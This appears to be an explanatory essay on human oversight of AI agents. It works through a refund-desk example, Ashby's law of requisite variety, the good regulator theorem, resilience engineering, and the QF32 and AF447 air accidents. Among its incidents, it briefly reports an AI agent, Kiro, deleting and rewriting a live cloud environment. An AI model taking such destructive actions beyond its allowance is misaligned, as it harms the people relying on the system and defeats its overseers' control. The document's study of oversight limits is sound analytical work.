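# Human oversight as a control mechanism for AI systems in unpredictable environments

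## What human overseers of AI systems are asked to do

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people, called overseers, to monitor the system while it works and to stop, correct or override it when something goes wrong. Aviation, nuclear power and factory production already had people supervising automatic equipment decades ago. The role has spread with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that choose their own steps towards a goal and carry them out with tools such as email, databases and payment systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The paper measures effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so monitoring that changes nothing does not count as effective oversight.

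An online shop might let AI agents handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. An agent reads the message, looks up the order, and pays, refuses or asks for a photograph. One employee supervises all the agents.

### The control loop

Control works as a loop, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides into sensing, decision-making and intervention. The paper draws on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A thermostat, for example, senses a room's temperature, decides whether it is too low, and switches on the heating if so. It then senses the temperature again, because the heating has changed the room and the weather may have changed.

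A disturbance is anything in the environment, such as a cold wind, that would push the outcome away from what people want unless something responds. Whatever responds is the regulator, which can be a device, an AI system, a person or a whole organisation. The refund agent is a regulator. The shop wants to refund honest claimants and refuse dishonest ones, and the disturbances are broken kettles, lost parcels and people who lie about them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent's work as the same kind of loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In the post's example, an agent is filing travel expenses when the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch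 the expense policy.

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the task, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes. In their hospital example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist compares the marks with the images, judges that an incorrect mark endangers the patient, and changes the report. Other staff run the same loop more slowly. A clinical safety officer looks for trends across many scans, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool for some kinds of case.

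This outer loop can break in several places. The relevant information has to reach the overseer, who has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the skill and permission to act, and an action that will still work. For example, a refund supervisor who spots a wrong payment after the money has gone can't correct the error if there is no way to recall the payment.

### Four places for a person

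The most direct arrangement, known as having a human in the loop, is for the overseer to approve each action before it happens. For example, an agent proposes to pay $40, and the supervisor clicks yes or no on the request, called an approval prompt. In principle this is the strongest form of oversight, since no money moves without a person's consent. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve prompt after prompt until their attention slips, often while trying to get their own work done with the same agent. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points to systems in which the person has no real room for judgment from the start and only confirms a decision the computer has already made.

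Builders tend to require human approval only for some actions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of loops, which are written set-ups that let coding agents work through many steps without a new instruction for each. Of these loops, 36 per cent included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in a system already in use. A business following that pattern might require approval only for transactions above $100.

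Overseers can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic built this into its coding tool, Claude Code, because users sometimes stopped paying attention to repeated prompts. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts and interrupt it later. However, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* cites an earlier experiment which found that people trust plausible-looking plans too easily, and concludes that human approval should come at the irreversible step. Anthropic also says that agents often run into things their plans did not cover.

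An overseer can instead watch the system and intervene when necessary, which is called being "on the loop". The refund supervisor keeps a dashboard open, lets payments go through, and halts an agent that behaves oddly. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as the current default, and many expected a shift to watching. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at first, with their control gradually loosened as confidence grew.

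Anthropic measured how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that new users let it run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, so they seem to have changed how they supervise the agent rather than simply neglected it. These findings do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

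The supervisor can also review refunds afterwards, reading a sample of yesterday's and correcting the bad ones. This works when someone can find the error and undo it easily. Manheim and Homewood give bank fraud as an example: a bank that misses a fraudulent transfer as it happens may still catch it in time to reverse it. They also suggest measuring supervision roughly by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. If the refund supervisor looks at half of all payments, recognises 60 per cent of the wrong ones among them, and recovers the money in 80 per cent of those, the result is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, so about three quarters of the wrong payments are not recovered. One review is not enough because, as *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) observes, a fleet of agents goes on producing new behaviour after an audit.

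In the last position, the overseer sets limits beforehand. Anthropic lets users mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. The shop might cap refunds at $200 and block any payment to an account other than the one that paid. Such limits work at any speed because nobody has to watch each action. Fuel injection in a car engine is controlled this way because it is far too fast for a person to supervise. But someone has to know in advance what to forbid. Manheim and Homewood say that limits can suffice without a person only if designers formalise all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits need to apply.

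A sensible refund desk would use all four: a cap, approvals for large sums, a dashboard, and a weekly sample that someone uses to adjust the cap.

### Oversight and control

These positions do different things but often share one name. Manheim and Homewood propose separating control from oversight and calling the two together supervision. In their scheme, control acts before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact or belongs to management and governance, and it mostly detects failures, repairs them, or gives people incentives to avoid future ones. Under these definitions, the refund cap and the approval button are control, and the weekly sample is oversight.

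Watching a dashboard fits poorly into the division between oversight and control. Manheim and Homewood class it as active oversight, even though it happens in real time, because watching prevents nothing by itself. An overseer who sees trouble still has to trigger a control, such as a stop command. Manheim and Homewood also accept that the boundary depends on what one counts as part of the system. A production line with an inspector who throws out bad products can be seen as a machine under oversight or as a single system with control inside it.

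The distinction matters when a company says that its agents operate "under human oversight". That might mean an employee can stop a wrong payment, or that an employee will read about it after it has been made. Most writers, including Gaube and colleagues, still use "oversight" for both, so anyone assessing a particular arrangement needs to ask whether the overseer can still change the outcome.

### Variety, and why rulebooks run out

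Variety is the number of distinguishable states or events in a situation, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. Suppose the shop's refund form asks whether the parcel arrived, whether the item is damaged, and whether the customer wrote within thirty days. These three yes-or-no questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases, or three bits. Ten more would bring the total to 8,192 cases. Control, though, depends on how many cases need different responses. If the shop only ever pays, refuses or asks for a photograph, the eight cases need at most three responses. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby introduced the term and used it to formulate a law about how many responses a regulator needs.

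Cases that differ in a way nobody thought to ask about are harder for a rulebook to cover than a large number of cases, since computers handle long lists well. For example, a manufacturer may recall a kettle an hour before a customer writes about it, or a woman may ask for the refund due to her dead father, whose bank account is frozen. In an open environment, such cases keep arriving. Chin and colleagues add that the range of situations also shifts as norms, beliefs and knowledge change, so responses that are sufficient today may not be sufficient later.

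Their higher-stakes cases show the same thing. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. In December 2025 the AI agent Kiro deleted and rewrote a live software environment at Amazon's cloud service, and the outage lasted over thirteen hours. In the early 2000s, ambulance crews who followed the standard protocol for catastrophic bleeding from a limb could give worse care than was possible, because the protocol did not yet reflect what doctors had learned about tourniquets in Afghanistan and Iraq.

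Agents make it even harder to list possible failures in advance, because developers design them to work without step-by-step instructions. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that no one can write down all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures before release, and that testing enough of them costs more than most companies can afford. Somebody must therefore judge the agent's actions while it runs, which is the main argument for having overseers.

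### What the AI system leaves over

An AI system can handle a wide variety of cases. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that AI assistants were handling two thirds of its customer service chats. Without them, an employee would have had to work out what each of those customers wanted. Klarna shrank its workforce, later admitted that it had gone too far, and began hiring again. Chin and colleagues interpret this as Klarna gaining capacity from AI, then losing some capacity when employees left.

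The system also adds variety of its own. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that contradicted the airline's policy. Agents have more scope for this than chatbots. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, note that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it, and that a small mistake can cascade because agents act quickly across many systems. The refund agent might pay the wrong person, close the complaint and mark the kettle as returned to stock before anyone checks.

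*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' agents, goes further, arguing that unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially" because the variety of agents' behaviour multiplies with their number, tools and autonomy while the variety of human responses stays fixed. Agents' behaviour does become more varied, but this doesn't establish that unaided oversight must fail, because many different mistakes call for the same response. A supervisor who can freeze a payment, for example, does not need a separate remedy for every way an agent might have got it wrong.

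Human overseers are asked to handle the cases that AI agents can't settle correctly. Suppose agents process a thousand refund requests in a day. They settle 970 correctly, pass ten to the supervisor as unusual, and get the other twenty wrong without any sign of doubt. The supervisor is responsible for all thirty, but the twenty errors look just like the 970 correct decisions.

Companies use human supervisors because fixed rules cannot cover every situation, but supervisors have limits too. They become overloaded when more cases arrive than they can examine, as when a thousand customers write at once. After a long run of correct refunds, they can become complacent and check less than the error rate and the stakes warrant. Their response may take effect only after the money has gone. They also lose practice, since supervisors whose agents settle nearly every claim seldom settle one alone. Adding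 supervisors helps only up to a point because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) remarks, the cost of effective oversight can erode the autonomy that made the agents worth having. Gaube and colleagues warn of a worse outcome, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The central problem of human oversight is whether people with these limits can handle the range of situations that the rules could not, and what equipment, staffing and time that would take.

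## How many different responses a controller needs

The law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on how many different responses a regulator needs to keep outcomes acceptable. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, derived it from a two-player game played on a table of letters. All the conditions the law depends on are visible in the game.

### The table game

Player D supplies the disturbances and player R is the regulator. D moves first and picks a row. R sees which row it is and picks a column. The letter where the two meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*. The first table in Ashby's book suits R very well:

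| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and gets an *a* every time. R could force *b* or *c* just as reliably. At the refund desk, the rows would be kinds of claim, the columns would be the supervisor's possible responses, and the letters would be the possible outcomes.

To get a general result, Ashby considers only tables in which no letter appears twice in the same column, so R can't get the same outcome for two different disturbances by repeating one response. Suppose there are 12 disturbances (rows) and 4 responses (columns). Each letter can appear in at most 4 rows, once per column. Whatever responses R chooses, the outcomes for all 12 disturbances must therefore include at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 different letters. If *a* is the only acceptable outcome, at least 8 of the 12 disturbances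 lead to an unacceptable one.

In general, a table with r rows (disturbances) and c columns (responses) has at least r/c different outcomes. With one response, there are as many different outcomes as disturbances. A second response can at best halve that number, and the reduction may be smaller if the table is badly arranged.

Ashby says the law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a fact about arranging letters in a rectangle, much like the fact that four objects can form a square and three can't, so no new invention will overturn it. But people have to check whether a real situation resembles such a table. One of Ashby's exercises shows how easily a situation can differ from it. A butler has only whisky, gin and sherry, and doesn't know which of three guests is coming. Mr. A will take sherry or wine, Mrs. B gin or brandy, and Mr. C red wine, brandy or sherry. Gin and sherry are enough for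 all three guests, because sherry gives the same good outcome for both men.

The count also doesn't measure whether the outcomes are good. R could produce the same letter every time, and it could be the wrong one, as when a shop refuses every claim.

### The law in bits

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Twelve disturbances are about 3.58 bits and four responses are 2 bits, so the outcomes have at least 1.58 bits of variety, which is the logarithm of 3.

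Some disturbances are more common than others, so Ashby also proved the law using entropy, the information theorist Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to say which of several possibilities has occurred. In full, the law reads:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

- H(E) is the entropy of the outcomes, which the regulator wants to keep small.
- H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances.
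- H(R) is the entropy of the regulator's responses.
- H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the regulator always answers a given disturbance in the same way.
- K is passive buffering, meaning variety that the surroundings absorb without anyone reacting.

Ashby's example of buffering is a tortoise's shell, which turns many different blows and bites into much the same slight disturbance inside. At the shop, if the budget can absorb a few dollars either way, nobody has to distinguish an overpayment of $3 from one of $7.

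The proof starts from the uncertainty left about the disturbance once we know the response, which is H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). For a fixed response, outcomes vary at least as much as the remaining disturbances, less whatever the buffer absorbs. Outcomes overall must vary at least that much.

*The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a reference page from the Principia Cybernetica project, credits a later writer, Aulin, with adding the term H(R|D), though Ashby's own entropy proof already contains it. The term, which measures how uncertain the response remains once the disturbance is known, matters a good deal for overseers. A supervisor who picks among eight buttons at random has 3 bits of response variety, but H(R|D) is also 3 bits, so the two cancel and the supervisor regulates nothing. Having many responses helps only if the regulator matches them to what has happened.

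Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Either poor information or a limited ability to act can narrow that channel. In fog, a railway signalman can still move the signals but doesn't know where the trains are. A stuck rudder prevents a helmsman from steering away from rocks he can see.

In the game, R sees the disturbance before responding, but many real regulators detect only its effect. The thermostat on a water bath, for example, responds to a cold flask only when the water starts to cool. Ashby showed that a regulator of this kind can never be perfect, because it gets its information from changes in the outcome, and the steadier it holds the outcome, the less information it gets. It is still useful where small errors warn of large ones. A refund supervisor who relies on customers' complaints has the same problem.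 Complaints won't reveal undeserved refunds, because the fraudsters who receive them will not complain.

### A supervisor with 600 decisions an hour

Suppose the refund agents make 600 decisions an hour, and each needs one of eight responses from the supervisor, such as letting it stand, reversing it or freezing the account. If all eight are equally likely to be right, each choice takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and an hour's decisions take 1,800 bits. A supervisor who can handle 20 decisions an hour supplies 60 bits, one thirtieth of that amount. Under the conditions of the table game, and with no buffering, at least 1,740 bits of variety remain in the outcomes.

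In practice one response is usually right far more often than the others. Say that letting the agent's decision stand is correct 95 per cent of the time, and that the other seven responses share the remaining 5 per cent equally. The average demand per decision is then

0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(7/0.05) ≈ 0.427 bits

and for 600 decisions it is about 256 bits. The demand has fallen by a factor of seven, and it looks as though a supervisor who supplies 60 bits can now meet nearly a quarter of it.

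But the supervisor can't tell which 30 of the 600 decisions are exceptions without reading them. A supervisor who reads 20 decisions picked at random will find one exception on average. Because most decisions now end in the same answer, those 20 account for only about 8.5 of the 256 bits, which is again one thirtieth. The formula measures the variety of the responses but not the work of inspection, which hasn't changed.

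Of the 256 bits, about 172 are needed to identify which decisions are exceptions, and about 84 to choose among the seven remaining responses for each of the thirty exceptions. Even if a perfect filter passed on only the exceptions, a supervisor who handles 20 cases an hour would leave ten of them unsettled.

Searching doesn't always require reading everything. Ashby imagines looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take far too many centuries to be practical. Asking which half contains the atom, then halving again every second, would take just over four minutes. Halving requires questions that cover a whole group at once. A shop has a few of these, such as whether the day's refunds for returned goods match the total value of those goods. But when one decision in twenty is an exception, nearly every large group contains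 one, so halving rules out very little. If the exceptions fall independently, finding them all would take an average of at least 172 yes-or-no questions an hour, even if the questions were perfectly chosen.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Writers on oversight often cite a second result alongside Ashby's law. Its slogan is the title of the paper that proved it, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. *The CASE Framework* takes this to mean that a regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, and Chin and colleagues take it to mean that a decision-maker needs a good model of the environment. The theorem proves neither claim, so it does not show mathematically that overseers must understand the systems they oversee.

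Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. The proof assumes that the system's states occur with fixed probabilities and that the state and the response together determine the outcome.

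To see why, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in the right direction, would make the distribution of outcomes less even and so lower its entropy. This is a contradiction, because an optimal regulator already keeps the entropy as low as possible. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep just one response for each state without loss.

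That list is the "model" of the title. It could be a lookup table on a card. It may give many states the same response, and if one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives it satisfies the theorem. The proof doesn't require the regulator to picture, predict or understand the system. Conant and Ashby themselves point out that some regulators that are not models in their sense succeed equally well but are needlessly complicated. Success is measured by low entropy, so a shop that refuses every claim also regulates perfectly, because its outcome never varies.

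So the theorem doesn't show that a refund supervisor has to understand the refund agents. It starts from a known set of states. Conant and Ashby allow the probabilities to drift slowly, and the list then has to change with them. But a new kind of claim has no entry on the list, and somebody has to work out what the entry should be. There is probably a good argument that overseers need understanding, and it would begin with those missing entries.

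### Responses that exist and responses that get used

Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. They argue that only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law. By this measure, if a supervisor's software offers eight responses, only those the supervisor will use count. A heating system that could warm a house in a blizzard will still leave it cold if the owner has capped its power to save fuel. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during office hours, so when an incident occurred outside them, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians even though it had capable aircraft of its own.

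The gap can also open because the regulator can't tell situations apart. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply the law to the AI agent itself and split its variety in two. Output variety is the range of things the agent can do, and internal variety is the range of situations it can represent as different. The smaller of the two limits how many situations the agent can match with different responses. The same limit applies to a human supervisor. Eight buttons are of little use if the dashboard only shows a red or a green light, because the supervisor can then distinguish only two situations and match at most two responses to them. Wang and colleagues also recommend ensuring that the communication link is adequate before trying to improve decision-making, which in this example would mean improving the dashboard first.

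Adding responses also has a drawback, which Wang and colleagues call a selection cost. An agent with a very large repertoire has to use some of its capacity to search it. They suggest working from a small set that fits the task and using the rest only when that set fails. A supervisor with sixty possible responses would presumably end up doing the same.

Employers often narrow effective variety on purpose. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and alignment, where alignment means that the people or systems doing the work pursue the goals of whoever assigned it. A delivery company rarely gives its drivers unlimited discretion, because a driver who can improvise around a closed road is also freer to act against the company's interests. This trade-off is awkward for overseers, because a strict script makes them consistent and easy to check, but the company hired them to handle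 cases its scripts didn't cover.

### Large and small problems

A regulator can have enough responses in total and still have the wrong kind. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) extends Ashby's law to cover this case. It describes a system as a set of components and pairs each component with the conditions it has to respond to. A regulator matches its environment only if every component can respond differently when its own conditions require it. The regulator therefore needs at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale, where complexity at a scale is roughly the amount of information in a description at that level of detail.

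One of their examples is a pair of thermostats in two rooms. If the rooms need heat at different times, a single switch for both can't heat each room when it needs it. Another example is government policy. A national education policy fails towns that have different needs, while leaving each town to make its own trade policy fails because trade requires coordination between towns.

The two kinds of complexity trade off against each other. Under Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's sum rule, the complexities at all scales add up to a total that depends only on how the components behave individually. Suppose each of 100 refund agents has a pause switch that is equally likely to be on or off. If the switches work independently, there are 100 bits of complexity at the finest scale and none above it. If one master switch moves them all together, there is one bit at each of the 100 scales. The total is 100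 either way, but independent switches can deal with 100 unrelated problems, while the master switch can deal with one problem that affects every agent.

Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, make the same point about bodies and armies. Muscle fibres pull together and can move a limb. Immune cells act mostly on their own and can deal with bacteria, but they can't perform a coordinated movement such as catching a baseball. Norman and Bar-Yam argue that hierarchies suit large, uniform problems and fail on small, varied ones because the details needed for local decisions don't reach the top. Their argument rests on theory and analogy, but it fits the refund desk. A manager who sees only daily totals won't notice that a woman is claiming for her dead father. Ten supervisors, each reviewing separate claims, may see a few odd payments without realising that a software update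 has made every agent overpay by 2 per cent.

### Whether the law rules out human oversight

*The CASE Framework* turns Ashby's law into a test for companies. Human variety, multiplied by the gain from supporting tools and organisation, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. The paper uses this inequality to argue that unaided oversight must fail, and proposes it as a standard for certifying oversight.

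The inequality should count only the agents' states that require different responses. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam define the environment this way, merging any states that don't. Wang and colleagues instead count all distinguishable states and require the regulator to have at least as many. The butler with three guests is a counterexample, since he needs only two drinks if two of the guests can be served the same one. Similarly, one freeze button can cover many of the agents' mistakes because they all require the same response.

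How far this helps depends on the goal. If the shop only wants to stop wrongful payments, freezing works for almost everything. If it also wants to pay every honest customer by Friday, freezing is a bad outcome for some claims, and the supervisor has to tell which ones. The more a company expects from its overseers, the more their job resembles the tables in which no letter repeats. The law is therefore a weak argument against overseers who only need to stop things, but it becomes much stronger when they are also supposed to put everything right.

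Even with the right quantities, the law gives only a necessary condition for complete regulation. A supervisor with ample capacity could meet it and still pick the wrong response each time. A supervisor who doesn't meet it can't regulate completely, but their oversight can still be useful. Ashby discusses an ecologist who can achieve only a fraction of the control they would like, and who has to decide whether to use it on outbreaks of a disease or on its spread. Similarly, a supervisor who can check only 20 refunds an hour can check the 20 largest.

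The refund desk example also shows how much a certificate would depend on the arithmetic. With 1,800 bits of demand and 60 bits of human capacity, the required gain is 30. Someone who used the 256-bit figure for demand instead would calculate a required gain of about 4, and would certify a desk that still misses most of its exceptions.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* uses the law more modestly, describing its argument against relying on a single audit as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". It also points out that people can regulate a legal requirement only if someone has made it measurable, some channel carries the measurement, and a decision rule connects the measurement to an intervention. The inequality doesn't include these conditions. If the shop's records don't show which customers the agents turn away, nobody can correct unlawful discrimination, however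 many responses they have.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law a "limited tautology". He argues that treating it as an empirical truth ignores a wide class of contrary cases and may lead designers to overlook workable controllers. Ashby would have accepted half of this, since he said that the law comes from the table and not from experiment. The criticism does apply to anyone who concludes that people can't control agents because agents do many things, without checking what the table looks like.

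### Regulators that build regulators

The strongest reply to the argument comes from the last chapter of Ashby's book, on amplification. Ashby compares the law to the conservation of energy. A crane doesn't create energy, but its driver can lift loads no person could because the driver's small movements direct power from another source. Similarly, people can't directly magnify their capacity to regulate, but they can supplement it by building or choosing something that regulates for them. The capacity of a regulator they build can exceed their own.

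Ashby gives the example of a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, which is one bit, so a year of corrections takes 36,500 bits. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the owner gets about 36 times as much regulation over the year as they put in.

The thermostat saves its owner work because all 36,500 corrections are of the same two kinds. If every disturbance were new and needed its own device, the owner would do at least as much selecting as before. This is a problem for overseers in open environments, because rules and software can already handle the cases that repeat, which leaves overseers the ones that don't.

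An AI agent is a more useful helper here than a thermostat because it can respond sensibly to cases its designers never listed. But people then have to inspect its responses to find out whether they were sensible. Ashby names three other ways to deal with a shortage of responses: accepting lower standards, enlarging the regulator, and discovering that the disturbances are less varied than they seemed.

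### If the AI system keeps growing

All of this concerns a system of fixed size, but an AI system might instead grow steadily larger and more complex. If we generously assume that it always reports truthfully, recognises every problem it meets, and asks a group of people whenever it is unsure what they would want, four things could happen.

The questions could multiply until people can't think fast enough to keep up. People would then lose control of the system even though it still deferred to them. Alternatively, people could increase their own mental capacity as fast as the system grows.

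The number of important questions per hour could also stay roughly constant. This would take some luck, or a lot of work, because the share of decisions that need a person would have to fall as fast as the total rises. If 5 per cent of 600 decisions an hour need a person, people face 30 questions an hour. If the total rises to 6,000, the share has to drop to 0.5 per cent to keep the number of questions at 30.

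Finally, the system might stop needing to ask people questions. If a limited amount of information is enough to specify what people want, they can supply it and stop monitoring. That would be easy if the description were short, but if it were closer in size to a complete description of a human brain, the system might have to keep consulting people, or simulations of them, about every major decision.

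The law rules out successful oversight only when there are more questions than the people can handle. The likelihood of that depends on how quickly the number of decisions needing different human responses grows, a fact about the system and its work that can't be derived from the law. The assumptions were also very favorable to oversight. At the refund desk, the agents' twenty unflagged errors never reached the supervisor, so a supervisor could settle all ten claims that the agents did pass on and still miss two thirds of the cases that needed a person.

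## Whether people can handle what no rule foresaw

Companies keep people in charge of automatic systems partly because they expect people to improvise. A refund supervisor may have no rule for a woman claiming on behalf of her dead father, but can phone her, ask who is handling the estate, and send the money to that person. Long before AI agents existed, safety researchers were arguing about how far an organisation should rely on this ability.

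### Closing the gaps in a design

Resilience engineering, a school of safety research, studies how people keep complicated systems working as conditions change. It holds that every design is incomplete and that operators compensate by adapting. Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, bases the argument on whether a system is "tractable". A system is tractable if people know how it works, can describe it quickly and without too much detail, and it does not change while they are describing it. Few large organisations meet the last condition. By the time somebody has written the procedures, the equipment or the customers have changed, and workers have to fit the procedures to situations the writers did not foresee.

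Hollnagel contrasts two theories of safety. Under Theory W, a system is safe because its designers foresaw every contingency, its procedures are complete and its operators do what they were trained to do. Variation in what people do is therefore a threat, to be reduced with more rules, barriers and automation. Under Theory Z, a system is safe because people work around design flaws, interpret procedures sensibly, and notice and correct failures. Because time and information are limited, these adjustments are approximate and occasionally lead to accidents, but they also produce the successes, so an organisation that eliminated them would lose the successes too.

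Industrial disputes provide some everyday evidence for this. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) point out in *Variability* that workers can hold up production by following every regulation to the letter, which they could not do if the regulations were enough to run the workplace.

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) describes a brittle system as one that performs well within the range of disturbances it can handle, but whose performance collapses when events push it past that range. Woods calls the opposite quality graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch the range when a surprise arrives. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle and the refund agents have no category for recalls. Agents at a brittle refund desk refuse several hundred valid claims in one morning, while the supervisor at a more extensible desk notices the pattern, borrows two colleagues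 and writes a temporary rule.

These arguments show that somebody will have to adapt, but not that people adapt well or that a company can count on them to do so when it matters.

### Designing the hazard out

In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, calls waiting until a system is running and then expecting operators to deal with its hazards "the most dangerous approach". Designers make 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety while the system is still a concept, and removing a hazard at that stage is usually cheaper than guarding against it later.

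Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) gives an example from hospitals, where staff sometimes connect a tube to the wrong line. The best solution is to design the connectors so that the wrong ones don't fit together. A policy telling nurses to check the tubes will reduce mistakes but probably won't eliminate them, and a way to detect and reverse a wrong connection only limits the harm. The shop's block on paying refunds into a different account works like the connectors, since it prevents a kind of fraud that a supervisor could only watch for.

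Leveson doesn't want to remove people from these systems. She writes that engineers keep them because nobody can define the safe action for every situation. But people can be flexible only if the design gives them early enough information that something is wrong, and some means of intervening. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. The highly trained operators tried to respond, but they had lost their instruments and the electrical power they needed to act.

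People can also lack more ordinary information, such as who is responsible for a task. In one hospital, a new kind of operation required the nurse to give a drug beforehand that similar operations had never required. Nobody told the nurse, the electronic record didn't specify who was responsible, and everyone involved assumed that someone else had given the drug. It was missed three times before investigators looked at the whole arrangement. The staff might have adapted well if any of them had noticed that nobody was giving it.

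If Hollnagel is right, taking away people's discretion should cause more failures as conditions move further from those the procedures were written for, even when everyone follows instructions. If Leveson is right, equally capable people should succeed where the design gives them information, time and controls, and fail where it doesn't.

Hollnagel wants organisations to study how ordinary work succeeds. Leveson replies that success makes people overconfident. People who skip a step without consequences conclude that it was unnecessary, and they find the boundary of safe behaviour only after crossing it. Ale and colleagues add that believing people will cope can weaken efforts at prevention. A society that can rebuild a collapsed bridge is resilient in one sense, but that ability doesn't justify accepting bridges that are likely to collapse.

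The milder forms of these positions are compatible. The software blog Surfing Complexity concludes that depending on human adaptation is dangerous but inevitable, so organisations should reduce the need for it and build the expertise to do it. The positions still differ on how well designers can predict a system's behaviour. In an unpublished paper quoted on the blog, Leveson writes that the design of an engineered system is known and that predicting its behaviour is usually possible. That premise is doubtful for agents built on language models, because developers train them instead of specifying what they do. Designers can still remove hazards around such an agent, for example by limiting which accounts it can pay, but they are less likely to be able to remove hazards within the agent itself.

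### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010 an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. Four minutes after take-off, at 7,000 feet, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments tore through the left wing and cut about 650 wires, damaging the hydraulics, brakes, flight controls and fuel system. According to Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, the damage exceeded what official guidance for certifying aircraft had predicted for this kind of failure.

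The crew had a lot of information, but in an awkward form. The cockpit monitoring display produced a stream of fault messages, most with a procedure attached. The second officer walked through the cabin to look at the wing. On the way, a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out the leak on the in-flight entertainment screen, which showed the view from a tail camera.

They also had time, because the aircraft was controllable, the autopilot still worked and there was plenty of fuel. They asked air traffic control for a place to circle, expecting to need 30 minutes for the procedures, which took about 50. They then worked out whether the damaged aircraft could stop on the runway and tested how it handled. They landed about an hour and three quarters after the engine failed and stopped 150 metres from the end of the runway.

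Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit because a senior captain was training another to check crews. Together they had more than 72,000 flying hours. One could fly while others read and questioned messages and went to look.

The pilots mostly followed procedures, and the ATSB found that they had managed the event competently and in line with standard practice. But when the display instructed them to move more fuel between tanks, they declined because they no longer trusted the fuel system. They also missed a call on the emergency line from the cabin crew, who had seen the damage, because they mistook the horn for another fault warning and cancelled it.

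### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up too far. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

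The French investigator, the BEA, found that no message on the monitoring display clearly showed the pilots that the airspeed readings disagreed. The display did mention a maximum speed, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alarm sounded for most of the first 46 seconds. Later the stall warning became misleading. The computers discarded the sensor readings behind it whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. At least twice, the pilot apparently reacted by raising the nose again, and the warning stopped.

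The incorrect speed readings lasted about a minute at most, but in that time the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. The captain came back after about a minute and a half, when recovery was probably already impossible.

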